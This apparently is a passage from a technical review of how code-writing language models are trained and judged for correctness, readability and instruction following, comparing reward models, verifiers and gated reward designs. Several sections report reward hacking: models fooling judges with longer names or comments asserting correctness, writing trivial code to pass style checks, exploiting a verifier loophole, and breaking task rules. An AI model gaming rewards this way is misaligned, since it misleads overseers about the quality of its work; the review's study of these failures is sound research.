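Both versions return 2 for "3,5,3" and 1 for "7", so they pass the same tests. The tidy version is easier to read and follows the usual conventions for names and documentation. It is also much faster on long lists, because the untidy version compares each number with all the distinct numbers before it, which takes about five billion comparisons for 100,000 distinct numbers. The untidy version is also dangerous, because `eval` executes whatever the user types, including a command to delete files.

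But the tidy version crashes on an empty string, when it should return 0 as the untidy version does. Tests that don't include an empty string would miss this, and so might a judge who likes short, clean code. Adding `if part.strip()` before the closing brace fixes the bug, and most users would rather get that small change than a rewritten file.

Some of these qualities are much easier for a program to check than others. A linter, which scans code for style violations, can reliably enforce a line length or a documentation format, and counting changed lines is simple. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, collects evidence on how well checks for the other qualities work. In one study, running time varied by 12% between identical runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by only 0.03%. A widely used security scanner found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities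 in Java programs. Readability is the hardest to check. In one benchmark, language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

### Adding style instructions to programming problems

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, tested whether models can follow style instructions and still write working code. It used 30 instructions that a program can check, such as keeping lines under 79 characters, limiting the number of branches in a function, or documenting code in a given format. Once a user gives such an instruction, obeying it is a matter of checkable correctness, like keeping to a word limit.

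The researchers added up to five instructions to each problem in LiveCodeBench and in BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. They tested 31 finished models but left seven out of the LiveCodeBench results because too many of their responses were incomplete. With five instructions, models solved an average of 5.85% fewer problems on BigCodeBench and 6.61% fewer on LiveCodeBench. These are relative losses, so a model that solved 48% of the BigCodeBench problems would lose a little under three points. When the instructions came one at a time, after the model had written a first version, models obeyed more of them, but the loss on BigCodeBench rose to about 9%. When the instructions came together, the best model obeyed all five in only 47% of the BigCodeBench tasks.

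Zhong and colleagues write that the pass rate fell in every model, but their detailed results include exceptions. With five instructions in the prompt, Claude 4 Opus solved about 2% more BigCodeBench problems and GPT-4o mini solved about 13% more LiveCodeBench problems. The average loss is probably larger than ordinary style requests would cause, because the researchers discarded instructions that a trial model followed easily and that didn't reduce the number of problems it solved.

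They then compared the models' scores with ratings based on more than 800,000 votes on coding questions at LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). For each model they computed

α · (instruction following) + (1 − α) · (share of problems solved),

and looked for the α that best predicted the ratings. On BigCodeBench, the ordinary correlation was highest at α = 0.4. From the published scores of the 30 models with ratings, it works out at about 0.66 for tests alone, 0.70 for instruction following alone and 0.75 for the mixture.

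The best mixture can't do worse than either measure alone, because α can be 0 or 1. The finding therefore depends on the size of the improvement, which is modest. On LiveCodeBench, tests alone predicted the ratings better than instruction following alone. The voters had not asked for these 30 instructions, so the instruction score probably reflects a general habit of doing what users ask. The comparison involves only finished models, so it doesn't show how training on style preferences would affect the ratings or the test results.

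### Reward models that judge five qualities

A developer who wants to train for readability or security needs a reward that detects them. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested more than 50 reward models, including six of their own, on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. In each pair, one program was better in correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Many pairs came from GitHub and showed a program before and after a developer improved it. The table shows how often some of the reward models scored the better program higher.

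| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

Athene-RM-70B had the best average of the existing models and the best score on speed, but 67% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. AceCodeRM-32B, which specializes in code, did worse than chance on memory and readability. Even on correctness, most existing models did much worse on code from real projects than on contest solutions, and they struggled to tell a partly correct program from a fully correct one.

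Paul and colleagues trained models on more than 350,000 code preferences, with a prompt that usually named the quality to judge. The models' lead is large, but part of it may come from the similarity between the training and test data. Much of the training data came from GitHub through the same selection process as the test pairs, though from different projects and earlier dates.

They did not use any of these reward models to train a model that writes code. They did have the reward models rank 40 solutions to each contest problem, which is closer to what training requires, and theirs did about as well as the best existing specialists. But in Shang and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's ranking accuracy was only weakly related to the results of training, so the effect of training a model with these reward models remains unknown.

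### Training directly on code preferences

In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) trained five small models on code preferences without a reward model. Each test-passing pair contained a preferred program that had passed its tests and a rejected one that had failed, so this part of the study used a preference method to train for correctness. Other pairs covered instruction following, readability, complexity, style and explanation.

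After fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they applied either DPO or BoNBoN. BoNBoN teaches a model to imitate the best of several of its own answers, while widening the gap between the best and the worst. The table shows results for the versions that had already learned to follow instructions. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with many more tests, and the quality score is a judge model's average rating out of 10.

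| Model | HumanEval+: before | DPO | BoNBoN | Quality: before | DPO | BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 62.8 | 62.8 | 59.8 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 64.0 | 65.9 | 64.0 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |

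DPO raised the HumanEval+ score of only one model, by three problems, and BoNBoN raised none. Only Llama clearly improved in judged quality, mostly in instruction following, complexity and explanation. Llama also lost accuracy on HumanEval+ after training on programs that pass tests. Part of the loss had appeared during fine-tuning, before DPO or BoNBoN. Sivapiran and Uddin describe one dataset for each model and goal, so the instruction-tuned Llama may have learned from answers by the weaker pretrained version.

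Gains were larger in models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Both methods raised the pretrained Llama's HumanEval+ score from 32.3 to 47.6. BoNBoN usually raised judged quality more than DPO, but the starting scores were very low. The largest gain highlighted in the study, 75% for CodeLlama, was a rise from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. The study's conclusion that preference training improves other qualities more consistently than test passing relies heavily on such percentages.

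The study also appears to have trained separate copies for test passing and for the other qualities. If so, Llama's higher quality and lower accuracy belong to different models, and the table shows how well each kind of training met its own goal but not how it affected the other. Such gaps are common in this field. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality besides the one they targeted.

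The researchers also measured the speed of programs from the models trained to pass tests, and these results do show one spillover. After DPO, the speed score rose by 0.5 to 3.6 points in four of the five instruction-tuned models. CodeLlama gained the most, although its HumanEval+ score did not change. Slow programs may fail tests by running out of time, in which case even pass-or-fail preferences would contain some information about speed.

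*RLPF* (2026) compared reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness with reinforcement learning that also rewarded speed. When only correctness was rewarded, 36.6% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline solution, compared with 15.0% when speed was rewarded too. Each figure comes from a single training run. In Nemotron-Cascade, training on general chat preferences raised LiveCodeBench scores by about ten points, but those scores measure only whether programs pass tests, not their other qualities.

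### Is clean code more likely to be correct?

Code that people prefer is plausibly also more likely to pass tests, because a programmer who understands a problem tends to write clear code, and tangled code hides mistakes. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) examined 65,663 Python programs by 73 finished models. Programs that passed their tests scored better on maintainability, although they were often longer and more complex. But this may be because some failed programs were incomplete, or because stronger models write code that is both cleaner and more accurate.

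Reward-model training gives some further support. Paul and colleagues used only readability preferences in the main stage of training their 8B model. It then picked the correct program in 76.6% of the correctness pairs, but the more readable program in only 71.1% of the readability pairs. The researchers note that developers often fix a program's behavior and improve its other qualities in the same change. But the model had already been trained on general preferences, and they don't report how well it judged correctness before the main stage, so the readability pairs may have added little to that ability.

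By contrast, *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) found almost no relationship between correctness and a combined score for code quality. Across 340 C# programs by four models, the correlation was 0.075, with a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.18. This figure pools 85 tasks, so programs with higher quality scores could still be correct more often than others written for the same task, which is the comparison that matters for training.

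Whether training for judged quality improves correctness depends largely on whether a model can change the features judges like without changing what the program does. A model needs some understanding of a calculation to break it into simple steps, but it can lengthen variable names without that understanding. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judge models were more likely to call a program correct when it had longer variable names or a comment declaring that it was correct. These changes can't affect test results, so a model trained on such judgments could earn a higher reward by making them, without writing more correct programs.

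Reward models have the same weakness. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward picked the correct program in 88.8% of the ordinary pairs, but in only 56–63% of pairs altered with tricks for fooling judges. The largest Themis model scored 81–83% on the altered pairs. Training on more varied preferences seems to help, though a policy under training could find tricks that the test doesn't include.

Automatic style checks can be gamed more crudely, because an empty function contains no style violations. Kadam reports that reinforcement learning on a single quality signal has produced models that write trivial code. Milder optimization can also do harm. In Kadam's own experiments, models that received no further training wrote several answers to each problem, and Kadam selected one using a score that gave weight to a style analyzer's warnings. For both Gemma models tested, the selected programs passed fewer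 hidden tests as the number of answers grew, so their higher-scoring answers were evidently no more likely to be correct.

Having models revise their code in response to the analyzer lowered HumanEval+ scores by up to 9.9 points, even though the revisions had to pass public tests. On contest problems published after the models' training, no technique had a detectable effect on correctness. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, whose solutions the models have probably seen. Revising a memorized solution can break it, which would explain the difference. But the contest results have wider margins of error, so they don't rule out a smaller loss on new problems.

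Clean code can also help correctness indirectly by making errors easier for reviewers to find. The bug in the tidy version of `count_distinct` is confined to one line, and anyone who thinks of trying an empty string will find it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers accepted more wrong programs after training had made the code more tangled. A preference for readable code could therefore help reviewers judge correctness more reliably, even if readable programs are no more likely to pass their tests.

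## Training on both kinds of reward

A developer who wants code that passes its tests and is easy to read can train a model with both a verifier and a reward model. But some ways of combining the two let an attractive style make up for an error.

### Four designs

Let c(y) be 1 if an answer y passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and let q(y) be the reward model's score for y.

| Design | Reward |
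|---|---|
| Separate prompts | c(y) on prompts with an answer key or tests, q(y) on all others |
| Weighted sum | a · q(y) + b · c(y) on every prompt |
| Gate | c(y) · (1 + σ(z)), where z is q(y) standardized within a group of answers to the same prompt |
| Stages in sequence | c(y) in one stage and q(y) in the next, or the reverse |

When the two rewards apply to separate prompts, no answer earns both, so style can't offset an error in mathematics. But this training doesn't reward clarity in mathematical solutions or check the facts in chat answers.

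The two rewards still affect each other through the model's shared parameters. In the earlier two-parameter example, the quality gradient (0.3, 0.2) conflicted with one accuracy gradient, (0.1, −0.4). Suppose a share p of the prompts has a verifier, and training on those prompts follows this accuracy gradient. The combined step is then

p · (0.1, −0.4) + (1 − p) · (0.3, 0.2).

To first order, training on both rewards raises accuracy if p is above 23% and quality if p is below 72%. Any p between those values improves both, although training on either reward alone would harm the other.

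The developer also has to bring the two rewards to a similar scale, unless the training algorithm removes the original scale. GRPO in its usual form does this by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and DPO does it by using only which answer scored higher.

With a weighted sum, a rise of b/a in the quality score fully compensates for a wrong answer. The ratio b/a needed to keep accuracy from falling depends on the policy, as in the earlier example with four kinds of answer, so a ratio that is high enough at the start of training may be too low later.

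Training in stages looks quite different from using a weighted sum, but the ideal solution of the preference objective makes the two equivalent. If one stage multiplies each answer's probability by exp(s · c) and the next multiplies it by exp(t · q), the result is proportional to

π₀ · exp(s · c + t · q).

In the ideal solution, training on the two rewards in either order gives the same policy as training once on their sum, provided both stages use the same prompts and each measures its KL penalty from the policy it started with. When the order matters in practice, the cause must be something the ideal solution leaves out, such as different prompts, unfinished training or shared parameters.

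### A gate applied to four answers

In Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues used the gate to teach their thinking models to follow exact instructions. The table applies the gate to four answers with invented reward-model scores and compares it with a simple sum.

| Answer | Reward-model score | z | σ(z) | Sum: c + z | Gate: c · (1 + σ(z)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 1.39 |
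| Correct, polished | 3 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| Wrong, very polished | 5 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | −1 | −1.34 | 0.21 | −1.34 | 0 |

The group's average reward is 0.5 under the sum and 0.75 under the gate. Under the sum, GRPO would therefore strongly favor the wrong but very polished answer and barely favor the correct, plain one. Under the gate, a correct answer gets more than 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so polish cannot make up for an error.

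Replacing z with σ(z) in the sum would also rank every correct answer above every wrong one. But the very polished wrong answer would receive 0.79 and the plain one 0.21. On a prompt where all the sampled answers are wrong, this sum would train the model to make its errors more attractive, while the gate would provide no training signal.

If all four answers were correct, the gate would rank them by quality alone. The rewards would also lie closer together, so dividing by their standard deviation would magnify the differences. The gap between the answers that score 3 and 1 would grow from 0.29 to 0.99. Once a model gets most of its training prompts right, a gated reward therefore mostly rewards quality and has all the weaknesses of the reward model that scores it.

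The gate also can't fully protect correctness when a model has to choose a method before knowing whether it will work. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and its correct answers have a quality score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another succeeds 60% of the time, with a score of 0.5. Under Wang and colleagues' gate, the expected rewards are 0.9 · 1.3 = 1.17 and 0.6 · 1.5 = 0.90, so training favors the more reliable method. If a correct answer earned only its quality score, without the guaranteed point, the expected rewards would be 0.27 and 0.30, and training would favor the less reliable one. The guaranteed point reduces this risk, but a large enough difference in quality would still reverse the order.

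### Following instructions without writing badly

Wang and colleagues introduced the gate because using the verifier alone had harmed judged quality in early experiments. A model asked for a summary of at most 300 words could earn the full reward with a terrible summary within that limit.

With the gate, the 8B thinking model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 89.9 to 86.3. The 14B model's IFEval score rose from 56.2 to 81.3, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 93.1 to 90.2. The stage undid the large IFEval loss from RLHF and kept most of the gain in judged quality. Wang and colleagues give no scores for the verifier alone, so it is unknown how much the gate contributed.

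As a side effect, the 8B model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics test also dropped from 75.1 to 72.3, though the 14B model's did not fall. Wang and colleagues link such losses to shorter and less varied reasoning after instruction training. The next stage, which trained on mathematics problems with a verifier, raised the 8B model's score to 80.2.

They also trained a "unified" 8B model without the gate. It can answer with or without a thinking phase, but its instruction training used only the non-thinking mode and only the verifier's reward. Its IFEval score without thinking rose from 50.1 to 90.4, while its Arena-Hard score with thinking fell only from 90.1 to 88.0. They suggest that a model that has been through RLHF is less likely to write poor answers when it doesn't think first, so training is less likely to reinforce poor answers that earn the full reward. The unified model started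 from different fine-tuning data and got about 3,000 steps of instruction training, compared with 800 for the thinking models, so this comparison doesn't show that the gate is unnecessary.

### Human examples in place of a reward model

The quality part of a gated reward can also come from human demonstrations. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, called the discriminator, to tell human answers from the policy's. The reward for a correct answer is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it, and the reward for a wrong answer is 0. The discriminator keeps learning alongside the policy, so a trick that works early in training may not work for long.

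Damani and colleagues tested the method on faulty Python programs from programming contests, each paired with a human fix. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 examples. Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs, against its instructions. Training with the gated reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the verifier alone, and kept the edits about as small as the human ones. Training with the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

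This gate doesn't guarantee a point for correctness, so it could in principle favor a less reliable method with a more human style. The bug-fixing results show no sign of this, but they measured style mainly by the number of tokens changed, which is only one of the things programmers care about. The method also has to train the discriminator, so the same number of training steps takes more compute than with a verifier alone.

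Human examples may also help when the verifier is flawed. In a number puzzle whose verifier had a deliberate loophole, a model trained with the verifier alone learned to exploit it. Training with the gated reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model exploited the loophole very little.

### Ranking answers without a combined score

A weighted sum has to specify how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. Pareto ranking avoids this by ranking one answer above another only when it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give an example with three programs and three tests. Program A passes the first two tests, program B passes only the third, and program C passes only the first. A ranks above C, but B can't be ranked against either.

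Their method, POLPO, scores each answer as DPO does and raises the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. In these rankings, answers that can't be compared may appear in any order the known comparisons allow. When there is only one comparison, the loss is the same as DPO's.

In a small synthetic programming task with 60 checks, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 attempts. Training with a reward only for passing every check never reached that level in 512,000 attempts, because the policy almost never earned the reward. Training with a reward for the share of checks passed reached it in 7 of 15 runs. Partway through training on one version of the task, the policy trained with this second reward wrote programs that passed 98% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular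 check.

The gains on ordinary code were smaller. On MBPP, with the same number of sampled answers and three training runs per method, POLPO solved 44.7% of the problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 42.5% when the reward was the share of tests passed and 41.5% when the reward was for passing them all. With a four-billion-parameter model, the scores were 67.9%, 66.6% and 66.5%, respectively.

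Avoiding a fixed exchange rate between the rewards did not remove the trade-off. On mathematics problems with added instructions, without a thinking phase, POLPO's answers satisfied all the instructions 81.4% of the time and were mathematically correct 26.9% of the time. When the reward required everything to be right, the figures were 55.7% and 31.4%. The share of answers that met both standards was nearly the same, at 21.4% for POLPO and 20.2% for the stricter reward.

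Yamashita and colleagues use only programs as checks, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about human taste. If one of the counts were a reward model's score, Pareto ranking would protect correctness less than a gate does. In the four-answer example, Pareto ranking could not place the wrong, very polished answer below either correct one, and would place it above the wrong, plain one.

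### Mixing chat and mathematics

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that training on chat alone made the model much worse at mathematics, and that mixing in mathematics problems prevented this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers for its own preference pairs. For mathematics, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer, while for chat it contained the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. AMC23, in the table, is another mathematics competition.

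| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 61.2 |

The mixed run kept almost all the gain from mathematics training and beat chat training on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that verifiable rewards help on Arena-Hard because many of its requests involve mathematics or code. The experiment can't establish this, because the amount of training differed. The chat-only run used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps. The mixed run used 50,000 chat prompts and 100,000 mathematics problems, for up to 15,000 steps. (The team used twice as many mathematics problems because about half of them gave no pair, the model's answers being all right or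 all wrong.)

The paper also reports AlpacaEval scores for these runs, but its scores for the original model and the chat-only run are identical to Arena-Hard scores reported elsewhere in the paper for the same models with a different judge. The Arena-Hard results are therefore safer to rely on.

It is unclear why chat training lowered the MATH500 score by 12 points here but raised it in every run by Yin and colleagues and by Bhaskar and colleagues. Starting from an instruction-tuned model can't be the whole reason, since Yin and colleagues' small Llama model was also instruction-tuned at the start. Longer answers are one possible cause. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length.

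Yin and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of mixing. All their one-stage runs had the same number of prompts and amount of training. In the mixed runs, half of the prompts came from mathematics and half from chat. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, including two-stage runs that had twice as much training.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
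| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mixed, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Verifier stage, then chat stage | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat stage, then verifier stage | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The model scored 2.4 points higher on MATH500 when the verifier was used for the mathematics half, but that difference could easily be chance. When Yin and colleagues reran the other mixed configuration with a different random seed, it scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME. The lower AlpacaEval score with the verifier seems less likely to be chance, since the rerun scored 52.5 there, but Arena-Hard scores were not lower with the verifier.

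Part of the AlpacaEval gap may come from scaling. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the run with two rewards, to bring them closer to the verifier's zeros and ones, but not in the run where the reward model scored everything. A different divisor might have given a different balance between the two skills.

With chat training alone, this model already scored nearly as well on most tests as it did with mathematics training, so the verifiable half of the mixture had little loss to prevent. Lanchantin and colleagues' model lost a great deal of mathematical performance under chat training, and the mixture made a large difference there.

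### The same two stages in either order

Yin and colleagues' two-stage runs scored higher on Arena-Hard than the mixed runs, and one of them had the best MATH500 score of all the runs. But a mixed run of the same total length might have done as well, so these results aren't evidence for training in stages. Comparing the two stage orders with each other is fair because both used the same prompts and the same number of rounds.

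The results don't suggest that the last stage has the most influence. The model that ended with chat was better at mathematics (83.2 against 80.4 on MATH500), and the one that ended with mathematics was better on AlpacaEval (52.2 against 48.8). These are single runs, and the differences are only slightly larger than those between random seeds.

The content of the second stage may matter as much as the order of the stages. When the chat stage was followed by training on web questions with a verifier, the AlpacaEval score was 60.4, almost as high as after chat training alone. When it was followed by training on competition mathematics instead, the score was 52.2. Web questions cover more subjects, so training on them may better preserve how a model answers ordinary requests.

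In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, the order mattered far more. Chat training after mathematics training lowered the MATH500 score from 58.7 to 33.3, even though the team chose the checkpoint partly by its mathematics accuracy. The reverse order gave 54.7 on MATH500 and the best Arena-Hard score. This comparison is less fair, because the initial chat stage had only 1,000 prompts and each second stage had 100,000. But a short chat stage alone lowered MATH500 to 35.0, so the length of the second stage can't explain all of the drop.

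These results are evidence against a general rule about which reward should come first. A verifier stage can largely restore a skill that earlier chat training harmed, but the order makes little difference when chat training does not affect the skill.

### Where large recipes put the preference stage

Wang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade with RLHF first, then on instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. In an early study, they had trained on mathematics and code before RLHF. They changed the order because RLHF made the reasoning less wordy, which gave the mathematics stage a stronger start and reduced the number of steps it needed. They also wanted to avoid ending with general training, which could overwrite specialized skills.

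The later stages lowered judged quality somewhat. The 14B model ended at 89.5 on Arena-Hard, keeping a little over three quarters of its gain from RLHF. Wang and colleagues expected limited forgetting, partly because the model trains on its own answers and partly because verifiers and reward models give high scores to many of the same qualities.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this recipe, moved the preference stage (RLHF). The team first trained a 30-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using only a verifier for reward. RLHF came after training on several other kinds of task and before training on long documents, programming and software repair. The team accepted that instruction training would hurt judged quality, because RLHF could restore it afterward with almost no effect on instruction following.

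Wang and colleagues had tried instruction training before RLHF in their unified model and got much worse results. The findings are compatible because the preference stage had changed. In Nemotron-Cascade it lasted about 800 steps, without a KL penalty, and used a reward model that scores each answer with a single number. In Nemotron-Cascade 2 it lasted about 30 steps, with a KL penalty, and used a much larger model that writes out its reasoning before comparing answers. A stage that short may do little harm wherever it comes in training. Yang and colleagues also trained only with thinking in the preference stage, because including answers without thinking badly damaged instruction following. They conclude that the best order depends on the model.

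NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model with RLHF as the last stage of reinforcement learning. The main stage before it covers 21 kinds of task at once, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. That stage already uses the preference reward model, so the recipe mixes both kinds of reward first and then trains on preferences alone.

*Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on one kind of task at a time led to severe losses on others, while training on all of them together was stable. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' observation that their single-subject stages rarely harmed earlier skills. The three recipes use different models, data, reward models and amounts of training, so we can't tell from their final scores which order is best.

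DeepSeek-R1's final training stage used verifiers for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones. DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, the Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 and the AIME score from 78.1 to 79.8. The stage therefore raised judged quality without a loss on AIME, but the scores don't separate the effect of the preference rewards from that of the verifiers.

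### Copying the best checkpoint for each skill

If every stage improves one skill and slightly damages another, the best checkpoint for mathematics and the best one for chat will be different models. Yang and colleagues put their skills back into a single model through distillation. For each prompt, the current model (the student) writes an answer, and the best earlier checkpoint for that kind of prompt serves as the teacher. Each token of the answer then gets the reward

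log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.92. When the two models agree, the reward is zero.

The design resembles separate prompts with separate rewards, except that a teacher replaces the verifier or reward model. Distillation combines several models into one, whereas Kim and Lee kept their solver and translator separate. Yang and colleagues used three teachers. The chat teacher was a copy of the fine-tuned model, further trained with RLHF, and another teacher came from the instruction and multi-task stages. For mathematics, they used the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning, because it was already strong.

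Distillation raised scores quickly. On the hard prompts in a newer version of Arena-Hard, it raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160 steps. In a separate run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, and reinforcement learning with a verifier reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

The number of steps is a poor measure of the total training required, though, because it leaves out the training of the chat teacher, which had itself been through RLHF. The results show that copying a skill from an already trained teacher takes much less training than learning it through rewards.

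### One dataset at a time

Mixing kinds of training makes it hard to tell what each contributes. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) therefore trained separate versions of a newer NVIDIA model on five datasets from their company, Surge AI. The datasets covered software engineering, complex instructions, office tools, charts and long documents. Hidden tests determined the reward for software engineering. For the rest, a judge model scored responses against an expert's answer or list of criteria.

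For instructions and documents, the reward was a weighted sum,

(share of criteria met + 0.5 if all are met) / 1.5.

The reward gives credit for partial success but favors complete success. An answer that meets 19 of 20 criteria earns 0.63 and one that meets all 20 earns 1, so the last criterion is worth about eleven times as much as any other.

Mehta and Chen compared each trained version fairly with the original model, using the same tasks and settings. Comparisons between datasets are not fair, because the tools, rewards and some training settings differed. Surge AI also built four of the twelve main benchmarks, and none of the twelve measures general chat preferences.

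Some skills transferred well. Training on single requests with complex instructions raised the score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, from 58.3 to 66.6. Training in software engineering raised the score on one software repair test from 86.9 to 92.1 but did not change the score on another, SWE-bench Verified, by more than the margin of error.

The clearest warning comes from AutomationBench, a set of office tasks with rules the model must not break. Training on document questions, without any office software, raised the share of tasks completed by 8.0 points, but it also raised the share in which the model broke at least one rule from 34.7% to 40.0%. Training on office tools raised completion by 12.7 points and lowered rule-breaking from 37.3% to 32.5%. Only the office-tool reward penalized forbidden changes, which probably explains why document training raised completion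 without reducing rule-breaking.
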